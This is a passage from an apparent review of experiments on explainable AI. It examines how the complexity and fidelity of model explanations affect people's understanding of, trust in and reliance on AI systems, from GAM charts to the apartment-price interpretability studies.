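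The figure for chunks is the least well supported of the three. Nearly every curve had between three and four chunks, so the data could barely separate the effect of an extra chunk on reading time from that of an extra curve. When the researchers entered curves and chunks as separate variables, more curves went with longer reading times, but more chunks in the same number of curves went with shorter ones. They then combined the two into a single figure. The calibration supports the claim that extra curves add reading time, but not that extra chunks do.

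COGAM, the program that uses this measure, produces many simplified versions of a GAM. It drops the features that reveal least about the outcome, straightens the curves that are nearly straight already, and smooths the others. To smooth them, it minimises

Σ (actual value − prediction)² + λ Σ ∫ f″(t)² dt

The first term is the prediction error. The second adds up how sharply each curve *f* bends, and a larger λ produces smoother curves. The designer chooses among versions that differ in load and accuracy. The researchers tested this on four datasets. On two of them, some versions were as accurate as the full GAM and as easy to read, by this measure, as a simple linear model with few features. On the third, every reduction in load also reduced accuracy. On the fourth, the simple linear model was slightly more accurate than the GAM.

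For the main experiment, the researchers chose a dataset of house prices and a COGAM version that was nearly as accurate as the full GAM, with a cognitive load nearly as low as the linear model's. They showed the linear model to 130 people, the COGAM version to 131 and the full GAM to 120. These participants had passed a chart-reading test, which only about one in five of those who started did. They studied their chart, knowing it would disappear, and then drew what they remembered. People with either of the simpler charts finished reading sooner and drew the relationships more accurately than people with the full GAM. All three groups were equally good at matching features to their graphs.

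The chart then reappeared, and participants calculated how much the price would change if one feature went from one value to another. The order was now reversed, as people with the full GAM made the smallest errors, followed by those with COGAM and then those with the linear model. People could read two heights off a curve and compare them, but a bar required them to multiply, and one participant complained about doing "a large portion of the math". Negative multipliers caused further confusion.

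Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with a lower cognitive load help people form more accurate mental models. Their memory results fit this, but their results on counterfactual ("what if") questions don't. A designer who chose the chart that was quickest to read could pick the one that people use worst for those questions. Memory is also a doubtful test for explanations that stay on the screen, because the full GAM was hard to memorise but its readers didn't need to do so.

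Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, tested the bends directly. They showed 57 people single curves, with no indication of what the curves were about, and collected ratings of mental effort on the nine-point scale. Across 144 curves, the best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs:

predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

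This formula accounts for 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. A similar formula that uses visual chunks accounts for almost as much, 85.7%. Because the formula is logarithmic, each kink adds less to the predicted effort than the one before. The first adds almost a full point and the twelfth adds about 0.1. The predicted effort is 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50.

An average difficulty rating doesn't show how much people disagree. When participants chose which of two curves was harder, the formula's prediction matched their choice 75% of the time, contradicted it 16% of the time and was a tie for the rest. Even the average human rating matched individual choices only 80% of the time. The ratings measure perceived difficulty, although a preliminary analysis found that more people misread values from the curves with higher predicted effort. The curves had no labels,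 so participants couldn't tell whether a kink was noise or the most important fact about the model, such as an income above which the risk of default suddenly drops.

### What people like to read

The satisfaction ratings in the alien experiments suggest that people prefer shorter explanations, but Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *Explainable agency*. They studied a system that detects events such as illegal fishing by chaining logical rules together. They shortened its explanations in three ways: cutting restated facts and trivial logical steps, cutting the rules that link facts to conclusions, and cutting background knowledge. In an online study, 111 people compared a fuller and a shorter explanation side by side and rated whether each was understandable, detailed enough, satisfying, complete and trustworthy.

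In 10 of the 18 comparisons, the fuller explanation scored significantly higher on all five questions. However, restoring the restated facts and trivial steps to make the fullest version brought no significant improvement, and 65% of those who saw this comparison said the longer text contained no additional helpful information. Participants also saw little value in a reminder that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25, but they missed the linking rules when these were left out. One wrote that an explanation of a fog forecast was "disjointed" without a statement of why the listed conditions lead to fog. Five people with a defence background gave similar answers.

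Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Most of each alien explanation was irrelevant to any one question, whereas every part of the fishing and weather explanations contributed to the conclusion. Participants in the alien study also had to use the explanations, while Blom and colleagues asked only for opinions, so their study can't show whether the linking rules helped anyone predict the system's conclusions. It does suggest that people judge an explanation by whether its parts connect, and that shortening an explanation by cutting a connecting sentence may make it less satisfying.

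### Effort that people don't report

Ratings can also fail to reflect people's effort. White and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to read six short programs, three of them with the help of the Gemini chatbot, which they could ask anything. The students then answered four multiple-choice questions about each program without the chatbot. A motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed throughout, and the students responded with a button on the thumb.

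Students reacted 11.2% more slowly overall when they had AI help. They were 12.7% slower during reading and 6.9% slower during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. The researchers excluded moments when students were typing, since that would have delayed the button press. Quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, and students' ratings of their own workload on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). The students seem to have worked harder with AI without noticing it and without understanding the programs any better.

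This experiment tested AI assistance, not explanation formats. Reading the chatbot's explanations was only part of the extra work, because students also had to think of questions, switch between two screens and check the answers. The quiz was also easy enough that students got full marks on about half the programs, which left little room for AI to help. The questionnaire may have missed a real difference because it produced about 120 ratings, compared with 8,048 reaction times. Students also completed it after the quiz, so their answers reflected both the assisted reading and the unassisted test.

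A similar gap appeared in the COGAM experiment, which did compare explanations. People took longer to read the full GAM than the simpler charts, but their ratings of mental effort didn't differ significantly between the groups. The average rating was 5.77 on a seven-point scale, and Abdul and colleagues suspect that all the charts felt demanding to people who seldom read charts. Each participant also saw only one chart, whereas the people who rated dozens of curves for Kruschel and colleagues distinguished clearly between them. Comparison probably makes ratings more sensitive, but it isn't enough, since the programming students worked under both conditions and their ratings still showed no difference. A claim that an explanation takes no extra effort needs support from a behavioural measure as well as a questionnaire.

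### Does overload explain poor results?

An explanation may fail to help because it gives people too much to take in. Herm tested part of this idea with 246 medical students. Each student judged six chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, one without an explanation and the other five each with a different type of explanation.

| Explanation | Median effort (1–7) | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
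| None | 6 | 49% | 73 s |
| How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 s |
| What change would alter the output | 5 | 65% | 50 s |
| Similar cases | 4 | 68% | 60 s |
| Why the model didn't give the other output | 3 | 81% | 39 s |
| Why the model gave this output | 2 | 87% | 35 s |

Herm reports that lower effort went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.86). That correlation seems to compare only seven averages, one for each step of the effort scale, so it is weak evidence about individual students. More importantly, students reported the most effort and did worst when they had no explanation to read, answering a yes-or-no question with 49% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Too much information can't have caused that. A simpler reading is that students report more effort when they find a question hard, and that an explanation which points clearly to the answer both reduces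 effort and raises accuracy. Herm also warns that students may have relied too much on the easiest explanations, and leaves open whether they could detect the model's mistakes.

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* turns the overload idea into a mathematical theory. In it, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose that information from an AI system drains people's sense of control once it exceeds what they can hold in mind. If *I* is the amount of information, the sense of control tends to change at the rate

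μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

which is positive for small amounts and negative for large ones. At some point people stop using the system's help. The theory predicts that this happens sooner when explanations are more detailed, and later for people with a larger working memory. In simulations, a policy that gives information only while the user has capacity to spare does better than always showing everything or nothing.

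The simulations had no human participants. They can't show that too much information harms decisions, because their formula already assumes that decision quality rises with information up to a point and then falls. As evidence that explanations can do harm, Margondai and Mouloua cite accuracy of 55% with explanations of a whole model, compared with 81–87% with explanations of single outputs. They credit an earlier study, but the figures match those in Herm's table. In that table, the students supposedly overloaded by whole-model explanations did slightly better than they did with no explanation.

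The experiments that changed complexity alone give the overload account mixed support. Longer decision sets slowed people down but caused few extra errors, and people answered counterfactual questions best with the chart that took longest to read. But in the apartment-price experiments, described in a later section, people predicted a model's output less accurately when its explanation was longer. Time limits may affect the results. Participants in the alien experiments could take as long as they needed, so complexity could slow them down instead of causing errors, whereas a loan officer with a queue of applicants may have to stop reading. A direct test would lengthen an explanation without changing the information in it, and give some readers a deadline or a second task. If overload is the cause, the longer version should hurt those readers' performance most.

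## Experiments that vary fidelity

The first premise of the usual argument for explanations is that a truer and fuller explanation gives people a better mental model. To test this, researchers give people explanations of the same system, some truer or fuller than others, and find out what each person comes to believe about it. They can also check whether people notice when an explanation is false. If people notice, they may trust the system less, but the explanation is less likely to mislead them.

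### Four explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues tested soundness and completeness with 17 people without a background in computer science. Each person named five artists, and a program recommended songs. It searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, found the 15 with the most similar listening, and took 20 more artists from them. It then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about features such as a song's tempo and loudness that ends in a prediction. Each tree had learned from a different random selection of songs, and the program recommended the songs that the most trees predicted the person would like.

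Participants listened to up to eight songs with paper explanations in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. The explanations came in four versions:

| Version | People | Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | All 15 | Flow chart of the whole process; the program's certainty |
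| Medium on both | 5 | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | The program's certainty |
| High soundness, low completeness | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | None |
| Low soundness, high completeness | 4 | A tree with a single feature | All 15 | Flow chart of the whole process; the program's certainty |

All four versions also listed every song feature the program could use. To lower soundness, the researchers trained a simpler model to imitate the 100 trees and presented it as the reason for the program's choice. The sheet for the single-feature tree wrongly described the other features as "not used for this prediction", although the real trees combined several.

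The researchers counted each person's true statements about the program, subtracted the false ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10. People given the most sound and complete version got three of the four highest scores. Most of those given the medium version, which the researchers had expected to be the best compromise, scored near the bottom. The sound but incomplete version also produced some of the worst mental models. Its readers saw the same kind of trees as the group with the most sound and complete version, but only members of that group correctly described how the program chose songs in the final questionnaire. People given the version with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average score.

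Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. The evidence for this is thin, since each group had four or five people and the researchers ran no significance tests. If the explanations made no difference, a particular group of four would still take at least three of the top four places about 2% of the time. But the researchers hadn't predicted which group would win, so a fairer figure is the chance that any of the four groups would do this by luck, which is about 12%.

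The scoring may also have favoured completeness. It rewarded true statements about the whole process, and two groups had a flow chart of it. However, completeness also seemed to help people name the features, which every version covered equally. People with the two most complete versions named an average of 5.5 features correctly and 4.6 incorrectly, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for everyone else.

The effect of soundness is harder to judge because the sounder sheets were also longer. A sheet with several trees takes more reading than a sheet with one feature. People with the sounder sheets expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often (7.0 times per person, compared with 3.3), possibly because of the extra length. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that these sheets drew attention away from the rest of the explanation. They report that people in the high-soundness groups looked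 at the flow chart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the low-soundness group. But one of the two high-soundness groups never received a flow chart. If the average includes that group, people in the other group looked at the chart 1.6 times on average, which would count against the theory.

The researchers also compared the benefit people saw in learning about the program with the effort they reported. The version with low soundness and high completeness had the best balance, more than three times as high as the medium version or the sound but incomplete one. People also trusted it least. One complained about the repeated references to loudness: "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". These readers noticed a problem but didn't identify it, and they rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete when the opposite was true.

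An earlier and larger experiment also suggests that fuller information helps. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people a 15-minute tutorial on an internet radio service that adapts to its listener. Half got another 15 minutes on how the service worked, such as how it decided that two artists were similar. They found that people could quickly build sound mental models, and those whose models improved most over five days were more likely to get the music they wanted. However, a human tutor provided the information, and listeners who were more interested in the service might both learn more about it and adjust it better.

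### Lowering soundness step by step

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, lowered soundness without changing an explanation's length or appearance. They asked 200 people to predict whether an AI would put a wavy line in class A or class B. One stretch of each line decided the class, with a peak for A and a valley for B. The rest of the line rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so the deciding stretch was hard to find by eye. Some participants saw a heatmap that marked the stretch correctly. For others, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch. The "AI" was a classification rule that the researchers wrote themselves, so they knew exactly how accurate each heatmap was.

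The heatmap only showed people where to look, so they had to work out the rule themselves. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second 20 counted towards the result. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the deciding stretch | People | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
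| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People predicted significantly worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from 15 points worse to 2 points better. This is the best evidence for the part of the premise about soundness, since only the heatmap's position changed.

A steady decline that stops at chance would fit these results as well as the threshold Baer and colleagues suggest, which lies somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap and below which further errors make no difference. Accuracy fell by 6.6 and 8.1 points over the two steps down to 70%. At that level people were already doing little better than guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall further.

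Many people learned little even from a perfect heatmap. Of the 51 who had one, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs correctly, while many of the others were close to guessing. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 right. So lower soundness mainly reduced the number of people who could predict well. It may also have made the rule harder to apply for those who had found it. With a perfect heatmap, 12 of the 14 people who described the rule correctly got at least 16 predictions right, compared with only 8 of 17 at 85% overlap.

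People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, where predictions were close to chance, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with a perfect heatmap. Higher ratings correlated with better predictions only when the heatmap was perfect, and then only modestly.

Every participant had a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the shifted heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help. Participants also couldn't use their own knowledge of the subject to spot bad explanations, as people often can in practice. A loan officer might notice that an explanation attributes a decision to the wrong feature, but the wavy lines in this task were meaningless, so participants had no expectations about them.

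Earlier studies compared existing heatmap methods with different fidelity scores and found a much weaker connection between fidelity and user performance. Baer and colleagues report that one of these studies, by Colin and colleagues, used a similar prediction task with images and found no clear link between a method's score and people's accuracy. On some images, people's predictions were worse with the higher-scoring methods. But the methods' heatmaps also differ in appearance and complexity, which could hide an effect of fidelity.

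### Conclusions that the explanation doesn't support

Even a true explanation can leave people with false beliefs. According to Dana's counterfactual, the bank would have granted the loan if her income had been £45,000. She might conclude that income matters more to the model than any other feature, but a counterfactual gives only one change that would be enough to change the decision and doesn't rank the features.

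Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this kind of mistake with 200 people. They used two simple models so that every explanation could be completely true. The four types of explanation were the structure of the model, a picture of which feature values lead to which output, a counterfactual, and a ranking of the features by importance. For each type, participants judged one statement about information in the explanation and one about information missing from it.

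People understood what an explanation contained better than they recognised what it left out. The picture and the importance ranking were the easiest to understand, but they also led to the most unsupported conclusions. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than people who recognised the explanation's limits, so designers can't rely on readers to notice this mistake themselves. The order of the four explanation types is uncertain, because each was tested with only one pair of statements and some false statements may have been more tempting than others.

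The music listeners made similar mistakes. All 17 had a complete list of the program's features, but at some point each assumed that it used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the program considered lyrics. People rated whether the explanations included every important detail at 13 out of 21 on average, but those with the truest and fullest version gave 18. A complete list may not be enough unless readers know that it is complete. Measures of fidelity don't detect this problem because they compare the model with the explanation, not with what the reader concludes from it.

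### Do people notice a false explanation?

People's trust in a system depends on how often it is right, and may also depend on its explanations. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied both in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They analysed the answers of 286 people who judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw highlights on the four words that most influenced its output, others saw highlights on four random words, and the rest saw only the output.

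To check fidelity, the researchers cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. It gave the same output at least 97% of the time when the highlighted words were the influential ones, and 72% to 77% of the time when they were random. A coin toss would match half of the classifier's outputs, so even random highlights carried some information about it.

Participants then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire, with these average scores:

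| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. Highlighting random words reduced trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate, but highlighting influential words didn't. With the 97% accurate classifier, both kinds of highlights reduced trust by the same amount, so people don't seem to have distinguished between them. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a system that makes more mistakes, which could explain why the choice of highlighted words mattered only with the less accurate classifier.

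Participants' ratings of the 3% classifier show how much people rely on accuracy when they judge their own understanding. The classifier gave the opposite output to the best classifier, so it was just as predictable. Anyone who realised this could have been right 97% of the time by reversing its answers. But participants rated it much less predictable, at around 2.0 compared with 3.0 for the best classifier.

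The researchers also measured trust through behaviour, by secretly reusing the first round's tweets in the second and counting how often people gave up a correct answer to follow a wrong output. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases when influential words were highlighted, 17% when random words were highlighted and 6% with no highlights. True explanations seem to have increased overreliance here, but this classifier made only about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had about one chance to be misled, in groups of around 30. The 76% classifier made three or four mistakes per person, and the rates were almost equal, at 12%, 13% and 11% respectively.

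Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a larger experiment in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs. Each condition had about 83 people, who each guessed about ten ages. Three groups saw guesses from the same good model, along with heatmaps that differed by group. The first group's heatmaps came from that model and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines of the face. The second group's came from another model, which the researchers had trained on photographs with backgrounds that were brighter or darker depending on the person's age, and often highlighted the background. The third group's heatmaps highlighted random patches near the edges of the photograph.

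| What people saw | Average error | Rating of the explanations (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 years | |
| Model's guess | 8.4 years | |
| Guess and the model's own heatmap | 8.0 years | 5.37 |
| Guess and the other model's heatmap | 8.5 years | 5.05 |
| Guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 years | 4.71 |

The three heatmap groups were in the expected order, but the differences between them were not statistically significant, and no heatmap significantly changed how closely people followed the model. A small effect is still possible, because the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year and the gap between true and random heatmaps was only 0.7 years. The results are also compatible with random heatmaps moving people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's.

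Some participants noticed the false heatmaps and followed the model anyway. One thought the model was bad at finding faces but went along with its guesses because "the ages sound mostly correct". This was sensible in the experiment, since the guesses came from a good model and only the heatmaps were faulty. With a real system, though, a heatmap that highlights the wall behind someone's head could be the first sign of a serious fault, and people who judge the output only by whether it sounds right would ignore it.

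The true heatmaps contained useful information, but people may have been unable to extract it. The researchers looked through 200 of them and wrote a short guide that told people to check around the eyes and the lines of the face first, then around the mouth and nose. People who had this guide but not the model's prediction reduced their error by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw the prediction. Heatmaps without the prediction had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

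### When a random explanation helps

False highlights can even improve people's answers. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, and each participant judged 20 reviews. Unaided, people were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. People who saw the model's output were right 61.9% of the time. Those who also saw a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights were right 72.5% of the time. Another group saw the model's output with the same number of words highlighted at random.

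Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2025 using their framework, which values explanations by how much they improve decisions. Compared with the output alone, real heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), random heatmaps by 7 (3 to 10) and similar reviews by 8 (4 to 11). The intervals for real and random heatmaps overlap, so the data don't clearly show that the real ones were better, or that the two were equal.

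A random heatmap works like a placebo in a drug trial. It looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. With such a group, researchers can split the benefit of an explanation in two:

S(real) − S(prediction only) = [S(random) − S(prediction only)] + [S(real) − S(random)]

In the hotel experiment, about 7 of the 10 points came from highlighting words at all, and only about 3 from highlighting the right ones. If the only comparison group had seen predictions without explanations, researchers would have credited all 10 points to the content of the explanation.

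Random highlights can help because they make people follow the model more often, and the model was usually right. Suppose that the model is right in a share *q* of cases, and that people follow it in a share *t* of cases, no more often when it is right than when it is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, they answer correctly when they follow a right output or reject a wrong one:

accuracy = q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − t)

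Lai and Tan found that people followed the model 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. With *q* = 0.87, the formula gives an accuracy of 71% for real heatmaps and 67% for random ones. The actual accuracies were 72.5% and about 69%. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore what we would expect if people followed the model more often but were no better at spotting its mistakes.

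The gap between 78.7% and 73.4% was statistically significant, and Lai and Tan interpret it as a sign that people learned something useful from the real weights. People may have, but following a model more often doesn't show that they knew when to follow it. They followed right outputs more often than wrong ones with both kinds of heatmap, but that difference was statistically significant only with the random heatmaps.

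By the same formula, a placebo effect lowers accuracy when the model is right less than half the time. If an explanation makes people follow the model in 10 more cases out of 100, their accuracy changes by 10 × (2*q* − 1) points. They gain 7.4 points when the model is right 87% of the time, but lose 4 points on a set of difficult cases where it is right only 30% of the time. So an explanation that raises accuracy in an experiment with a good model may have taught people nothing, and it could make them less accurate on cases where the model is usually wrong.

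Details other than explanations can also have this effect. Lai and Tan falsely told one group that the model was about 50% accurate, which should have made its output seem worthless. This group still followed the model more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

Random highlights thus increased reliance on the hotel model, reduced trust in the two better tweet classifiers, and had no clear effect on guesses about age. These differences may depend on what people can check. Few people know which words give away a fake review, so ten random words look as reasonable to them as ten from a faithful explanation. But most people know which words make a tweet offensive, so a highlighted "the" looks wrong. If so, people are judging the explanation's plausibility rather than its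 fidelity, and would accept a false explanation that matched their expectations. The three experiments also differ in many other ways, and none included an explanation designed to be convincing but false. Papenmeier and colleagues leave that test to future research.

### Correct advice with a wrong explanation

Suppose the bank's model correctly refuses Dana a loan, but its explanation wrongly gives her five years in the same job as the reason. A loan officer who finds this reason ridiculous might overrule the refusal. An officer who believes it might accept the refusal and then hold steady employment against later applicants.

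Baer and colleagues describe three experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with an AI's help, and wrong explanations made their answers less accurate, particularly those of non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar effect when people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. People who had seen wrong explanations also did worse when they later worked without the AI. Cabitza and colleagues reported similar results for logic puzzles.

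Baer and colleagues object that these experiments measured how well people performed with the AI, so wrong explanations may have changed how much people relied on it without changing what they understood. This objection doesn't apply to Spitzer and colleagues' second result, because the participants were working alone and had no AI to rely on. That result suggests that the participants had learned something false about architecture. This is different from having a false mental model of the AI, but it may matter more to an employer whose staff learn their job from the system.

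These results seem to conflict with the small effects of random heatmaps. One possible explanation is that people can remember and reuse a written reason, whereas shading on a photograph is hard to turn into a rule. Another is that the incorrect explanations in these experiments were blatantly wrong. All three experiments compared only correct and incorrect explanations, so they can't show how much harm a slightly wrong explanation would do.

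*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes how, when a language model gives a wrong answer, a poor explanation can alert people to the error, while a credible one can persuade them to accept it. In that experiment, people who trusted the AI more performed worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that the quality of an explanation mattered more when it consisted of examples than when it listed features, and warns that good examples can make people overconfident in wrong advice. It also cites earlier evidence that correct examples attached to wrong recommendations misled experts more easily than others. Expertise may therefore help people reject bad explanations without protecting them from good explanations of wrong answers.

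"Quality" in these two studies differs from fidelity. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer shows the model's actual reason, however bad, and helps readers avoid accepting the answer only if they can tell that the reason is bad.

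## Seeing how a model works and noticing when it is wrong

A readable model is a good test of whether people can recognise a bad reason for a prediction, because its explanation is always accurate. If they can, a loan officer who sees the model's exact weights should catch more of its mistakes than a colleague who sees only its outputs.

A team at Microsoft Research expected the same. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, whose final version appeared in 2021, describes four experiments in which 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't change them to fit the results.

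### The same predictions, presented in four ways

The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. The model used either all eight or only bathrooms and floor area, and its weights were either visible or hidden. This made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The visible two-feature model was:

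price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A two-feature model and an eight-feature model would normally predict different prices, so one group might do better just because it had the better model. To prevent this, the researchers gave both models the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and chose apartments for which the two predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000, as participants saw them. With one exception, described below, all four groups saw the same predicted price for each apartment, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. However, the experiment can't show what happens when simplifying a model also changes its predictions.

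Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. They then saw twelve new ones. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The first ten were ordinary apartments, with these average results:

| Model | People | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate |
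|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | 252 | | | $331,000 |

The first column of errors measures forward simulation, which means predicting the model's output. People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at this than everyone else. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, even though they had enough information to calculate the output exactly. Showing people how the model worked therefore helped them predict it only when there was little to read.

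The next column shows how closely people followed the model. Following it would have helped on these ten apartments. Anyone who copied its predictions would have been off by about $165,000 on average, based on the actual prices in the paper's appendix. The researchers had expected people with the visible two-feature model to follow it more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. The first group reported more confidence in the model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but there was no significant difference in how closely the two groups followed them (p = 0.5).

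The last two apartments were unusual, and the model overpriced both. The first was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000. The two models' predictions matched for every other apartment, but for this one the two-feature model predicted $1.2 million and the eight-feature model $1.1 million. The researchers invented the second apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, so participants saw a prediction of $1.5 million. That is $700,000 more than the $816,000 it would give for the same apartment with one bathroom, even though the two extra bathrooms leave little room for anything else.

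People who could see the model's weights corrected its inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). Average estimates for that apartment ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million across the four groups. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, but people who could see the weights made larger errors relative to the actual price (p < 0.001). People without a model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than any group with one.

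The second experiment tested whether New York's high prices had confused people. The researchers divided the prices by ten, to match typical US prices, and recruited 750 new participants. The main results were the same. The average simulation error was $12,000 with the visible two-feature model and $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups. People again followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. They also again corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less when they could see the weights, a harm the researchers had predicted this time.

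### Anchoring or overload

The researchers suggest two reasons why seeing how the model worked made people worse at correcting its mistakes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants gave their own estimates with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed accurately, so for the odd apartments the guess on their screen was high. People who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed lower.

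The other is information overload, by which the researchers mean that a crowded display distracts people from the apartment, so they don't notice the three bathrooms. They distinguish this from the working memory load that other studies of explanations measure.

The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, wasn't designed to separate these causes, but it changed the procedure in ways that bear on both. People first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there was a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate. They never had to guess the model's prediction. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

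weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 300,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.75. The measure distinguishes people who moved toward the model's prediction from people who already agreed with it.

On the odd apartments, the researchers no longer found any harm from visible workings (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85). On the ordinary ones, the planned comparison between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again showed no significant difference. However, the appendix shows that the two groups with visible weights, taken together, moved further towards the model than the two with hidden weights (average weight of advice 0.64 in both groups, compared with 0.55 and 0.60; p = 0.001). In the first experiment, visible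 weights had instead kept people slightly further from the model (p = 0.016). The evidence therefore shows only that visible workings have a small effect on how closely people follow a model, and that the direction of the effect changes with the procedure.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 800 people and used only the two-feature model. They went back to the original procedure but left out the step in which people guess the model's prediction. Half the participants also saw a message that flagged odd apartments as possible outliers. One of these was the three-bathroom apartment from before, and the other squeezed one bedroom and three bathrooms into 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

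| Apartment | Model's workings | No message | With message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft (model's price: $1.5 million) | Visible | $1.43 million | $1.27 million |
| | Hidden | $1.32 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 sq ft (model's price: $1.1 million) | Visible | $1.03 million | $0.89 million |
| | Hidden | $0.92 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the formula gave estimates about $110,000 higher on each apartment than people who did not see it (p < 0.001 for both apartments). With the message, the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly. The message also lowered estimates among people who did not see the formula, so it was useful whether or not there was a formula to distract them.

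Together, the four experiments give this pattern:

| Experiment | Guessed the model's prediction first | Made own estimate before seeing the model | Outlier message | Harm from visible workings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | No | No | Found |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Not found |
| 4, no message | No | No | No | Found |
| 4, with message | No | No | Yes | Not found |

The third row is evidence against the first explanation. People who hadn't guessed the model's prediction had no guess to anchor on, but seeing the model's workings still did harm. Such anchoring may have added to the harm in the first two experiments, but the harm can occur without it.

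The remaining explanation is overload, which the researchers favour. If people overlooked the odd layout because of overload, a message pointing it out should help, and so should having them price the apartment before they see the model. But both results could have other explanations. The message may have worked by giving people a reason to doubt the model, whether or not they had already noticed the bathrooms. In the third experiment, people could see their own first estimate and may have anchored on that instead of the model's prediction.

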